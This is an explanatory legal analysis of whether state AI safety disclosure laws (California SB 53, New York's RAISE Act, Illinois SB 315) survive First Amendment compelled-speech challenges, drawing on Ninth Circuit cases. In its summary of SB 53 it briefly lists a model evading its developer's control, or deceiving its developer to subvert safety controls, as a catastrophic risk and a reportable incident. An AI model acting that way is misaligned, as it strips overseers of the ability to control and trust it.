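# Compelled-speech challenges to AI safety disclosure laws under the First Amendment

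## What the AI safety laws require and what the First Amendment restricts

AI safety disclosure laws require developers of the most capable AI models to tell the public or the government how they handle the risk of a disaster. California enacted the first one in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with laws based largely on California's wording. All three compel speech because they order companies to make statements that they might have worded differently or kept to themselves. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech, and the Supreme Court has long read it to limit the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it.

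The First Amendment question is whether a state may make an AI developer publish its own account of how its model could cause a catastrophe. Suppose a large company has trained a new model and assessed whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. California requires the company to post a summary of that assessment and its results by the time it releases the model. If the company sued, a judge would ask what kind of speech the law compels, how strong a justification the state needs to compel it, and whether the state has one. The answers depend heavily on what the company has to say and to whom.

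### What California's SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states.

*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties worth challenging in court apply only to large frontier developers.

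The act narrowly defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that, in a single incident, a model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or in causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes biased outputs, lost jobs, a fall in a company's share price, and harm from information that people could already find in much the same form elsewhere.

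A large frontier developer must first write a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework," and publish it on its website. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside evaluators, and its protection of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters set during training). The company must also cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

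The legislature chose the subjects the framework must address but let the developer decide what to say about each. The list doesn't set a danger threshold, require a particular mitigation or oblige the developer to hire an outside evaluator. But the developer must "implement" and "comply with" whatever it publishes, so the published framework is binding, and the state can fine a developer that violates it. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

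Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include a link to its website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, the model's intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. A company can put all this in the system card or model card, the technical document that AI labs customarily publish with a new model.

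Other statements go only to the government. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office must restrict access to staff who need to know.

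All frontier developers must also report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth requires no actual harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

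SB 53 also restricts some speech. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

A developer may redact what it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

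The statute caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity, according to the full text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Published summaries of the law disagree about the fines, probably because legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill, a change described in a California State Assembly analysis. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty, and it applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still produce the basic transparency report and the incident reports, but the penalty clause sets no fine for failing to do so.

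A separate chapter protects employees who work on these risks and report dangers or violations. Because it mostly regulates how a company treats its staff, it is closer to a conduct rule than to a disclosure law.

### Where New York and Illinois depart from California

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, then signed the amendment containing those changes in March 2026. The amendment replaced almost all of the original text. Illinois passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Dougherty (2026), reporting from the signing in Chicago, cites lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market.

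Both states kept California's computing and revenue thresholds, its definition of catastrophic risk and nearly all of the subjects it requires frameworks to cover. The dates, deadlines and fines differ.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendment March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
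| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Ownership and contact filing | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment lowered New York's fines from $10 million and $30 million, so older descriptions of the act overstate them.

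The filing requirement works like a license to operate. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement giving its business names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and has paid its share of the cost of running the program. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. A free-speech challenge to this requirement seems unlikely because the statement contains only routine business information.

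Another clause of the New York act could matter more, because it allows the set of compelled statements to grow by regulation, without another vote of the legislature. The new office that administers the law, inside the Department of Financial Services, may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it finds that they would serve safety and transparency. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, and that registration for large developers is open ahead of the January 1 deadline.

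Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it is the first state to do so. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars any financial interest between auditor and developer and forbids the developer to tie the auditor's fee to the result. The auditor's report must cover whether the company substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, and the quality of its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must post a summary of the findings and a redacted copy on its website. This is a new kind of demand from a free-speech standpoint, because Illinois will make developers publish someone else's assessment of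 them, including the criticisms, as well as the kind of self-assessment that SB 53 requires.

The framework and audit duties in Illinois both begin on January 1, 2028. The transparency-report clause has no start date of its own, so it seems to apply from January 1, 2027, along with the rest of the act. For that first year, large developers would apparently have to summarize assessments "conducted pursuant to" a framework that Illinois does not yet require them to have. Companies that already publish a framework for California can do this without much difficulty.

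### Why a duty to speak counts as a burden on speech

The classic compelled-speech case is *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977). New Hampshire stamped the state motto, "Live Free or Die," on the license plates of passenger cars and made covering the motto an offense. George Maynard, a Jehovah's Witness who found the motto repugnant to his beliefs, covered it anyway, refused to pay the fines and spent 15 days in jail. The Supreme Court ruled for him, reasoning that the freedom to speak includes the freedom not to speak, and that the state could not force him to display a message he rejected on his own car.

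The Court then examined the state's reasons, and this part of its analysis is relevant to AI. New Hampshire argued that the motto helped police identify passenger cars. The Court answered that the letters and numbers on the plate already did that, so the state could reach its goal without making Maynard display the motto. New Hampshire also wanted to encourage state pride and an appreciation of history. The Court held that the state's interest in spreading a viewpoint could not outweigh Maynard's right to refuse to display it.

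A safety report differs from the motto Maynard objected to because it describes a company's own tests rather than expressing a creed. The Supreme Court made this difference less important in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). North Carolina had required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors what percentage of the money they collected actually reached the charities. Although this information was factual and useful, the Court struck down the requirement, holding that compelled statements of fact burden speech just as compelled opinions do. It added that the state could publish the fundraisers' financial filings itself.

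If those two cases were the only law on the subject, much ordinary regulation would be at risk of being struck down. Governments routinely require companies to speak, in securities filings, on food labels and in medicine leaflets, and most of these requirements go unchallenged. Courts allow them by giving less protection to commercial speech, meaning speech tied closely enough to buying or selling something. Nobody seriously disputes that a state can make a company say some things about its products. The dispute is over how far that power extends and whether a report on catastrophic risk is speech about a product at all.

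### One required sentence under three tests

Courts use three tests for laws that compel speech, and *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains them in the context of AI statutes. To compare the tests, suppose SB 53 requires a large developer to publish this invented sentence: "In our tests the model gave untrained people expert-level help toward making a biological weapon, and we judge that our safeguards reduce this risk to an acceptable level."

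Courts start with *strict scrutiny* when a law dictates what a speaker says. The state must prove that the requirement is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing mass death is clearly a compelling interest, but the state would struggle to show narrow tailoring. The company's lawyers will argue that the state could receive the sentence in confidence, as California already does with reports on internal use. They will also argue that the state could run its own tests and publish the results, or regulate the safeguards directly. If an alternative would work about as well with less compelled speech, the requirement fails. Sokhansanj and Arnold observe that laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, and this requirement probably wouldn't either.

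*Intermediate scrutiny* applies to commercial speech and comes from *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about a ban on advertising by an electric utility. The state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The Supreme Court later explained that the last requirement demands a reasonable fit between ends and means, so a state does not have to pick the least burdensome option. Under this test, the existence of a confidential alternative does not by itself invalidate the requirement to publish the sentence. But the state does need some evidence, rather than speculation, that publishing it has a benefit, such as leading business customers to choose models differently or helping outside researchers catch mistakes in the company's testing. The company will reply that hardly any customers read system cards. Either side could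 win, and the result would depend a good deal on what evidence the state had collected.

The *Zauderer test*, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, is the lenient one. It covers required commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. A court upholds such a disclosure if it is reasonably related to a substantial state interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. If a judge applies this test to the sentence, the state very likely wins, because the statement clearly helps inform the public and the company has already done the testing, so writing up the result takes little extra work.

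The hard part is showing that the Zauderer test applies to the sentence. The first half of the sentence reports a test result, but the second half is a judgment, because no measurement can settle what level of risk is "acceptable." A judge who considers the sentence an opinion, or its subject controversial, will refuse to apply Zauderer and will use intermediate scrutiny instead, or strict scrutiny if the speech is not commercial. Some judges would confine Zauderer to disclosures that correct misleading advertising, which would exclude the sentence even if it were entirely factual.

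The same disclosure would probably fail one test, could pass or fail another, and would probably pass the last. Lawyers in these cases write at length about how to classify the speech because the court's classification often decides most of the case.

### Preliminary injunctions and the forecast of who will win

A company that objects to a disclosure law usually sues the official who would enforce it before being fined. It asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks enforcement while the case goes on. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the company has to show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction would serve the public interest.

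In speech cases, a company that shows it is likely to win tends to meet the other requirements for a preliminary injunction too. The Supreme Court treats even a short loss of First Amendment freedom as irreparable harm, and judges see little public interest in enforcing a law that is probably unconstitutional. Once the company plausibly shows that the law burdens its speech, the state has to justify the law, even at this preliminary stage. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, "serious questions" on the merits can be enough instead of a likelihood of winning if the balance of hardships tips sharply in the company's favor.

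When ruling on a preliminary injunction, a judge predicts who will win the case, quickly and mostly from written declarations. The ruling does not finally decide whether the law is constitutional. In March 2026, a federal judge denied a request by Elon Musk's company xAI to block California's training-data law, AB 2013, but warned, according to Sokhansanj and Arnold, that xAI might well prevail later. An appeals court reviewing such an order largely checks the judge's prediction. The practical stakes are still high, because an injunction can block a law for the whole lawsuit, which can last for years.

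Suits of this kind are often facial challenges, which claim that a law is invalid in general and not just as applied to one company. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court required challengers in speech cases to show that a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. That is difficult to show for the whole of SB 53, which covers release dates and contact details as well as risk assessments. A careful challenger would target particular duties. This is practical because all three statutes contain severability clauses, which keep the rest of an act in force if a court strikes down one part. A judge could block the requirement to publish risk summaries and leave the requirement to file confidential incident reports in place.

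### Lawsuits so far

Web and news searches up to early December 2026 found no suit challenging SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The searches did not cover Illinois's SB 315, whose duties have not yet begun. A plausible reason for the lack of known challenges in California is that SB 53 requires little that the leading developers were not already doing. The legislature found that the major companies had already made publishing such frameworks an industry practice. A company that published voluntarily can still object to being required to publish, but it will have a harder time arguing that the burden is intolerable.

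The most closely related lawsuits come from xAI, now called SpaceXAI. It sued over AB 2013 on December 29, 2025 (Goodwin, 2026), and the case is now before the Ninth Circuit. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undo other transparency laws, including ones already in force. In April 2026 the company also sued Colorado over a law on AI systems used in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. It argues, in part, that the law compels speech on contentious public issues (Insurance Journal, 2026). Colorado's law addresses different harms from the catastrophic ones in SB 53, but the constitutional argument would easily apply to both.

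A company could also raise a First Amendment challenge as a defense. On November 15, 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging, in the words of the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the company "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. That suit does not challenge any disclosure law, but a company that faced a penalty action under one of the three safety acts could argue that the duty it broke was unconstitutional. A court would then have to rule on a particular duty and a particular document. Developers that would rather not risk a penalty could seek an injunction before the laws take effect. New York's act and the first parts of Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027, so they would have less than four weeks to get one.

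## Deciding whether the required statements are commercial speech

In the Ninth Circuit, a law that makes a company publish a statement faces strict scrutiny unless the statement is commercial speech, so a state that loses on this point will probably lose the case.

Three recent Ninth Circuit rulings support this. The court held that two California reporting laws compelled noncommercial speech, and the challengers won both cases. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), it upheld an Oregon law on drug prices after finding that the law compelled commercial speech. Oregon had not claimed that the contested part of its law could survive strict scrutiny. All three laws required companies to report on their own practices, as SB 53 does, so the reasons for the different results matter to AI developers.

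### Narrow and wide definitions

The Supreme Court defines commercial speech, at its core, as speech that "does no more than propose a commercial transaction." The standard example is an advertisement offering a drug at a stated price.

The Court took a somewhat wider view in *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983). A contraceptive maker wanted to mail unsolicited pamphlets that promoted its products but also discussed venereal disease and family planning. A federal law restricted such mailings. The company argued that the educational material made the pamphlets noncommercial. The Court disagreed for three reasons, now called the *Bolger* factors: the company conceded that the pamphlets were advertisements, they referred to particular products, and the company had an economic motive for mailing them. No single factor settles the question, and speech can be commercial without meeting all three.

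Both definitions come from cases about things companies wanted to say, so they fit badly when a law makes a company say something it would rather not, such as a cancer warning. The Ninth Circuit has therefore also treated speech as commercial when it communicates the terms of an actual or potential transaction. It has applied that idea loosely, including to a Berkeley ordinance that made retailers warn customers about cell phone radiation and a San Francisco rule that made landlords give tenants the contact details of tenants' rights groups before negotiating a buyout.

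xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which asked the Supreme Court to review the Oregon case, proposes a much narrower rule. xAI argues that the lower tests apply only when a company is already speaking commercially. In its view, a law that makes a silent company speak is "just compelling speech" and must face strict scrutiny.

The choice of definition may determine whether the transparency report that SB 53 requires with a new model is commercial speech. The report offers nothing for sale, so its summary of catastrophic-risk assessments is not commercial speech under the core definition. The result under the Bolger factors is unclear. The report plainly refers to a particular product but isn't an advertisement in the ordinary sense, even if it appears on launch day. The parties would dispute whether the developer had an economic motive for publishing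 it. California would point out that the leading developers published such reports before any law required them, presumably because they saw some business value in it. A developer would answer that it now publishes them to avoid a fine.

The Ninth Circuit's looser approach helps the state most. Businesses choosing a model can use information about its intended uses, restrictions and known dangers, but the result of a bioweapons test has little to do with the terms on which a company buys a coding assistant. The safety framework is even harder to classify as commercial speech because it describes the developer's general approach, including its internal use of models that outsiders cannot buy.

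### Two California reporting laws that failed

The Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned California's AB 587, which required large social media companies to send the state attorney general a report twice a year, which the attorney general then published. Besides its terms of service, each company had to report whether and how it defined and moderated five categories of content: hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalization, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference. It also had to give statistics on the posts it had flagged in each category. The trial judge classified all of this as commercial speech and refused an injunction. The appeals court reversed that ruling for the reports on the five categories.

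The panel's decisive reason was that a company had to "recast its content-moderation practices in language prescribed by the State." The panel reasoned that the company would then be implicitly giving its opinion on whether and how to moderate controversial material. The reports also failed at least two of the Bolger factors, because they were not advertisements and the companies had no economic motive to produce them. A company could write "not applicable" if it had no policy on a category, but this option did not change the panel's conclusion. The panel observed that a company would face a backlash whatever it reported, including for having no definition.

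The panel said that a platform's terms of service and existing moderation policies may be commercial speech, and Sokhansanj and Arnold read the opinion as suggesting that a state could require companies to disclose them. AB 587 went too far because it elicited the companies' "opinions about and reasons for" their policies. An AI law that required developers to post whatever safety policy they already had would fit comfortably within that suggestion. SB 53 goes further by listing subjects that the policy must address, but these are subjects such as testing and the security of model weights, not racism or misinformation, and the developer chooses its own words.

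The same three Ninth Circuit judges had decided *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024) less than three weeks earlier. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required an online business to write an assessment of each service that children were likely to use. The business had to identify any risk of "material detriment to children" from its data practices and make a timed plan to reduce it. California argued that the First Amendment did not apply because the assessments went to the state in confidence, but the court rejected the argument.

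The court held that the assessments were noncommercial because they made businesses "opine on highly controversial issues of public concern" and not merely on their own products. The court reasoned that requiring a business to decide which material might harm children made it a censor for the state. The requirement met none of the Bolger factors and fell well short of satisfying strict scrutiny.

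*NetChoice* is the more worrying precedent for California because SB 53, like the children's code, makes a company assess a risk, explain how it will reduce that risk and report the results. The ruling also shows that the First Amendment can still apply to a report sent to the government in confidence, which is relevant to SB 53's summaries of risks from internal use.

The subject matter is different, though. Under the children's code, a company could not assess the harm without judging what children read and watch. The privacy group EPIC noticed at the oral argument that this mattered, and before the decision it predicted in *Ninth Circuit Signals Mixed Bag for Litigants in NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) that an assessment confined to data and design practices would probably fare better. A developer could reply that a chatbot's advice on making a weapon is also text, so a risk assessment under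 SB 53 also rates the danger of information. This reply has some force, but SB 53 covers only help that could contribute to mass casualties or enormous damage, and a company can measure that without judging what people should read.

### Why Oregon's drug-price reports counted as commercial

Oregon's law applies to drugs that cost at least $100 for a month's supply and whose price rose by a net 10% or more over the previous calendar year. The manufacturer has to report the price history, sales revenue, profit, several kinds of cost, the ten highest prices paid in other countries, and the "factors that contributed to the price increase." The state's regulation at the time required a narrative explaining all the major financial and nonfinancial factors behind the decision to raise the price. A state agency posts the reports on its website, except for trade secrets.

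The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, won in the trial court, but the Ninth Circuit reversed 2-1 on August 26, 2025, in an opinion by Judge Lucy Koh. The majority held that the reports were commercial speech because they "communicate product-specific economic information" about drugs that people can buy. It added that the information has no expressive meaning apart from the sale of those drugs. The court upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny, so it did not have to decide whether the Zauderer test applied.

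After *X Corp.*, the hardest part of Oregon's law to defend was the requirement that manufacturers give reasons for price increases. The majority reasoned that a manufacturer listing the factors it considered is reporting a historical fact and need not express an opinion. Oregon's lawyer had told the court that a short list, such as "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return," would suffice if it explained the increase. The manufacturer could add anything else it thought relevant, including an argument that others were to blame for high prices. The majority also reasoned that readers would understand that the state had chosen the categories, just as shoppers understand that the government decides what goes on a nutrition label. Nor, in its view, did the political controversy over drug prices make the reports noncommercial, since the Supreme Court has long held that an advertisement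 can touch on a public debate and remain commercial speech.

The majority also relaxed the Bolger factors. It pointed out that courts regularly treat product warnings as commercial speech even when the seller has a strong economic reason to omit them. If the lack of an economic motive alone made speech noncommercial, most compelled warnings would face strict scrutiny.

In a long passage that the case did not require, the *Stolfi* majority favored a separate rule for reports that go to a government agency, including reports that the agency then publishes. Under that rule, a court would apply strict scrutiny only if the report had to contain a political or ideological statement, and it would not need to decide whether the report was commercial speech. The majority cited Eighth Circuit and D.C. Circuit decisions in support, but it expressly declined to settle whether *X Corp.* ruled the approach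 out, because Oregon won either way. California can cite the passage in defense of SB 53's incident reports, but it isn't a holding. The passage would be of little help in defending the framework and the transparency report, which developers publish themselves.

### Judge Bea's partial dissent

Judge Carlos Bea thought that the Oregon law could probably require disclosure of list prices, revenue, foreign prices and how long a drug had been on the market, because these were factual and uncontroversial commercial information. He objected to what he called the pricing-strategy provisions, which covered the reasons for a price increase, the breakdown of costs, profits and the names of generic alternatives.

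Bea's test was whether the required content resembles what sellers disclose when they propose a transaction. In his example, someone buying a Ford pickup expects to hear the price, but not management's tariff forecasts or estimates of what competitors will charge. Bea also found that the pricing strategies failed two of the Bolger factors because they were not like advertisements and manufacturers had no economic motive to reveal them. If manufacturers had such a motive, he reasoned, PhRMA would not have sued.

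Bea's strongest argument was that *X Corp.* had already decided the question. AB 587 also required companies to report historical facts, including whether their policies defined hate speech and how they had applied those policies. The court still found an implied opinion in the answers. Oregon required explanations as well as facts, so he thought it called for more opinion than California had. He also rejected the claim that hate speech is intensely political but drug prices are not. He cited a September 2024 Gallup survey in which 47% of respondents ranked reducing drug costs as the most important issue for their vote or among the most important. He wrote that a company's constitutional protection should not depend on a judge's common sense about which subjects are political.

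Bea's argument about *X Corp.* is stronger. To show that Oregon's reports had no meaning outside a sale, the majority used the example of a manufacturer's distribution costs, one of the easiest items on the list. It is much less obvious that a company's reasons for raising a price lack wider meaning, since they might include its expectations about public anger or government action.

Bea's own test also doesn't account well for health warnings. Sellers don't normally include them in their offers, yet courts routinely classify compelled warnings as commercial speech. Bea had to treat those cases as a limited exception for statements that describe the product or communicate the terms of sale. An AI safety report only partly fits this exception, because it describes a product's dangers, as a warning does, but also explains the company's reasoning, as a pricing narrative does.

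### What moves a duty across the line

The cases differ most clearly in the subject of the required statement. AB 587 and the children's code made companies pass judgment on what other people said or read, while Oregon's law made drug manufacturers report on their own prices. An AI developer's risk assessment concerns the developer's own model, which makes it more like the drug-price reports, and this similarity is probably California's best argument.

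The distinction between fact and opinion is less helpful to the state, and much depends on the wording of the duty. Under the majority's reasoning in *Stolfi*, a company's reasons for a past decision are facts about that decision. A developer that writes "we released the model because our tests showed that the safeguards worked" is reporting what it did and why. But a law that made the developer declare whether its model was "safe" would compel an opinion. SB 53 mostly requires summaries of the company's completed assessments and their results, so California can present the duty as factual. A judge who reads *X Corp.* as Bea does would treat a summary of an opinion as an opinion.

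California's argument that the required statements are commercial speech is weakest on their link to a purchase. Oregon's legislature stated in its law that the reports should help buyers negotiate discounts, and Oregon is itself a large buyer of drugs. SB 53, by contrast, is meant to prevent disasters, and most of the people who would die in one have never bought anything from the developer.

An older case, *Environmental Defense Center v. EPA* (2003), gives the state some support. The Ninth Circuit upheld a federal rule that required storm sewer operators to educate the public about the dangers of dumping waste. The operators were participants in a market, but the education served public safety and had little to do with anyone's decision to buy. The court still relied on the reasoning behind the commercial-speech cases.

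Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may also be making a distinction that no doctrine formally recognizes. Judges seem more comfortable with disclosures that explain how a product works than with disclosures that imply it is harmful or undercut the company's message. A safety report contains both kinds. If Sokhansanj and Arnold are right, a judge will view a list of supported languages more favorably than a summary of how much the model helped people plan a biological attack.

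Based on current cases, a transparency report about a model on sale would more likely than not count as commercial speech under the majority's approach in *Stolfi*. The safety framework is a much closer call because so much of it concerns the company's internal decisions rather than a product for sale.

### Whether anyone can predict the line

Businesses complain that this makes it hard to predict which statements courts will treat as commercial. Within about a year, the Ninth Circuit treated a company's account of its moderation policies as noncommercial and a company's account of its pricing decisions as commercial. Even specialists could not readily have foreseen the first result, in *X Corp.* *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, observed that the decision departed from the Supreme Court's increasing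 signals that all compelled corporate speech is commercial. The uncertainty also matters well beyond social media. After *NetChoice*, the National Law Review pointed out that 18 of 20 state consumer privacy laws required similar assessments for some high-risk uses of data.

xAI makes a different complaint, which is that the majority's reasoning in *Stolfi* has no limit. Almost any fact about a company could help some customer decide whether to buy. On that logic, xAI argues, a state could make Rolex explain its prices or make a carmaker admit that a rival's SUV is better. A company would receive less protection simply because it sells things. The district judge in xAI's own case over AB 2013 has already treated training-data summaries as commercial speech because they inform potential buyers, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog.

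The two complaints conflict. If every statement about a product were commercial speech, companies could easily predict the classification. It is uncertain because *X Corp.* and *NetChoice* are still binding and limit what counts as commercial speech, and nobody knows exactly how *Stolfi* affects those limits.

Defenders of disclosure laws reply that the narrow definition would create more problems than it solved. In a brief supporting California in the AB 2013 appeal, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) point to ingredient lists, drug-interaction warnings and other familiar statements that propose no transaction. They also note that xAI's brief cited a 2001 Supreme Court decision for the rule that commercial speech does no more than propose a transaction, but left out the Court's statement that it is "usually defined" that way. Although it is a free-speech organization, the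 Knight First Amendment Institute argues in *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

The judges in *Stolfi* also disagreed less than the split decision suggests. All three were comfortable with the requirements for prices, dates and revenue, but they divided over those for explanations and strategy. If courts treated SB 53 similarly, its requirements for release dates, supported languages and contact details would be fairly secure. The risk summaries and the framework, which matter most for safety, would be most in doubt.

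The Supreme Court may redefine commercial speech. In February 2026, PhRMA asked it to review the Oregon ruling, in a case now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. PhRMA's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2026) contends that no other federal appeals court lets governments compel "product-specific" narratives under a weaker test. On June 22, 2026, the Court asked the federal government for its views. *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (Morgan, 2026) says the Court makes that request in only about a dozen cases a term. Morgan, who works for a legal group sympathetic to the challengers, takes the request as a sign that the justices are considering the case. If they took it and adopted the core definition strictly, most of what SB 53 makes developers publish would face strict scrutiny. The Ninth Circuit had to classify another set of corporate risk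 reports in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the challenge to California's climate-reporting laws.

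## How the Ninth Circuit divided California's climate reporting laws

On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a challenge to two California laws that make large companies report on climate change. The court let California keep requiring companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions. But it held that the state probably could not make them report the emissions of their suppliers and customers, or publish an assessment of how climate change threatens their finances. The case is the closest appellate precedent for AI safety laws because SB 53 also makes companies assess a future danger, describe what they are doing about it and publish the result.

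### What the two laws require

Governor Newsom signed both laws on October 7, 2023, making California the first state to require such reports, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the emissions law and later SB 53, and Senator Henry Stern wrote the law on financial risk.

SB 253, the Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act, covers companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. They must report their greenhouse gas emissions every year in three categories, as Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains. Scope 1 emissions come from sources the company owns or directly controls. Scope 2 emissions come from producing the electricity, steam, heating or cooling the company buys. Scope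 3 covers all its other indirect emissions, including those from suppliers and customers.

For a maker of frozen meals, for example, Scope 1 includes emissions from the diesel its own trucks burn, and Scope 2 includes emissions from generating its factory's electricity. Scope 3 includes emissions from the farms that grow its vegetables, the haulers it hires and the electricity that keeps its meals cold in other people's freezers. The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due on November 10, 2026, the day after the ruling. Scope 3 reports were to start in 2027.

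SB 261, the Climate-Related Financial Risk Act, has a lower revenue threshold of $500 million and requires disclosures that are less like accounting. Every two years, a company must post a report on its website that evaluates climate-related risks to its business and, according to the law firm Jones Day (2025), details steps to mitigate them. The frozen-meal company might have to discuss whether drought will disrupt its vegetable supply, whether future climate laws will raise its costs, and how it plans to adapt. The first reports were due on January 1, 2026. The Dispute Index reports that, by the court's estimate, SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 covers about 2,675.

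### How the case reached the appeals court

The US Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several California business groups sued in January 2024. Their *Amended Complaint* (2024) described the laws as an unlawful attempt to "regulate speech related to climate change." The groups also argued that the federal Clean Air Act overrode both laws and that the laws interfered with interstate commerce. Judge Otis Wright of the federal trial court in Los Angeles dismissed those claims, leaving only the First Amendment challenge. He put off ruling on its merits until the two sides had exchanged evidence, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

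The groups then asked for a preliminary injunction, which Wright denied on August 13, 2025. He found that both laws regulated commercial speech. According to the law firm FBT Gibbons, he considered the emissions figures required by SB 253 "purely factual and uncontroversial," so he applied both the lenient Zauderer test and intermediate scrutiny to that law. He applied only intermediate scrutiny to SB 261, whose reports are more narrative, and thought it would probably pass.

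On appeal, the Chamber challenged each of California's reasons for the laws, which were to inform investors, reduce emissions and prevent companies from misleading the public about their environmental records. It argued that investors' "curiosity" could not justify compelled speech, that nothing showed the laws would meaningfully cut emissions, and that the state had no proof of widespread corporate deception (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

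With the SB 261 deadline approaching, the groups also asked the Supreme Court in mid-November 2025 for an emergency injunction. The Ninth Circuit's *Order* (2025) of November 18 then blocked enforcement of SB 261 during the appeal but left SB 253 in force, without giving reasons. After that partial win, the groups withdrew their Supreme Court request a few days after making it, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*. In *Ninth Circuit Court Pauses Enforcement of Senate Bill 261* (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce, one of the plaintiffs, welcomed the pause and said that without it companies would have had to engage in speech that "can't be undone." Plaintiffs in compelled-speech cases usually argue irreparable harm this way, because a later victory does not retract a report that the public has already read.

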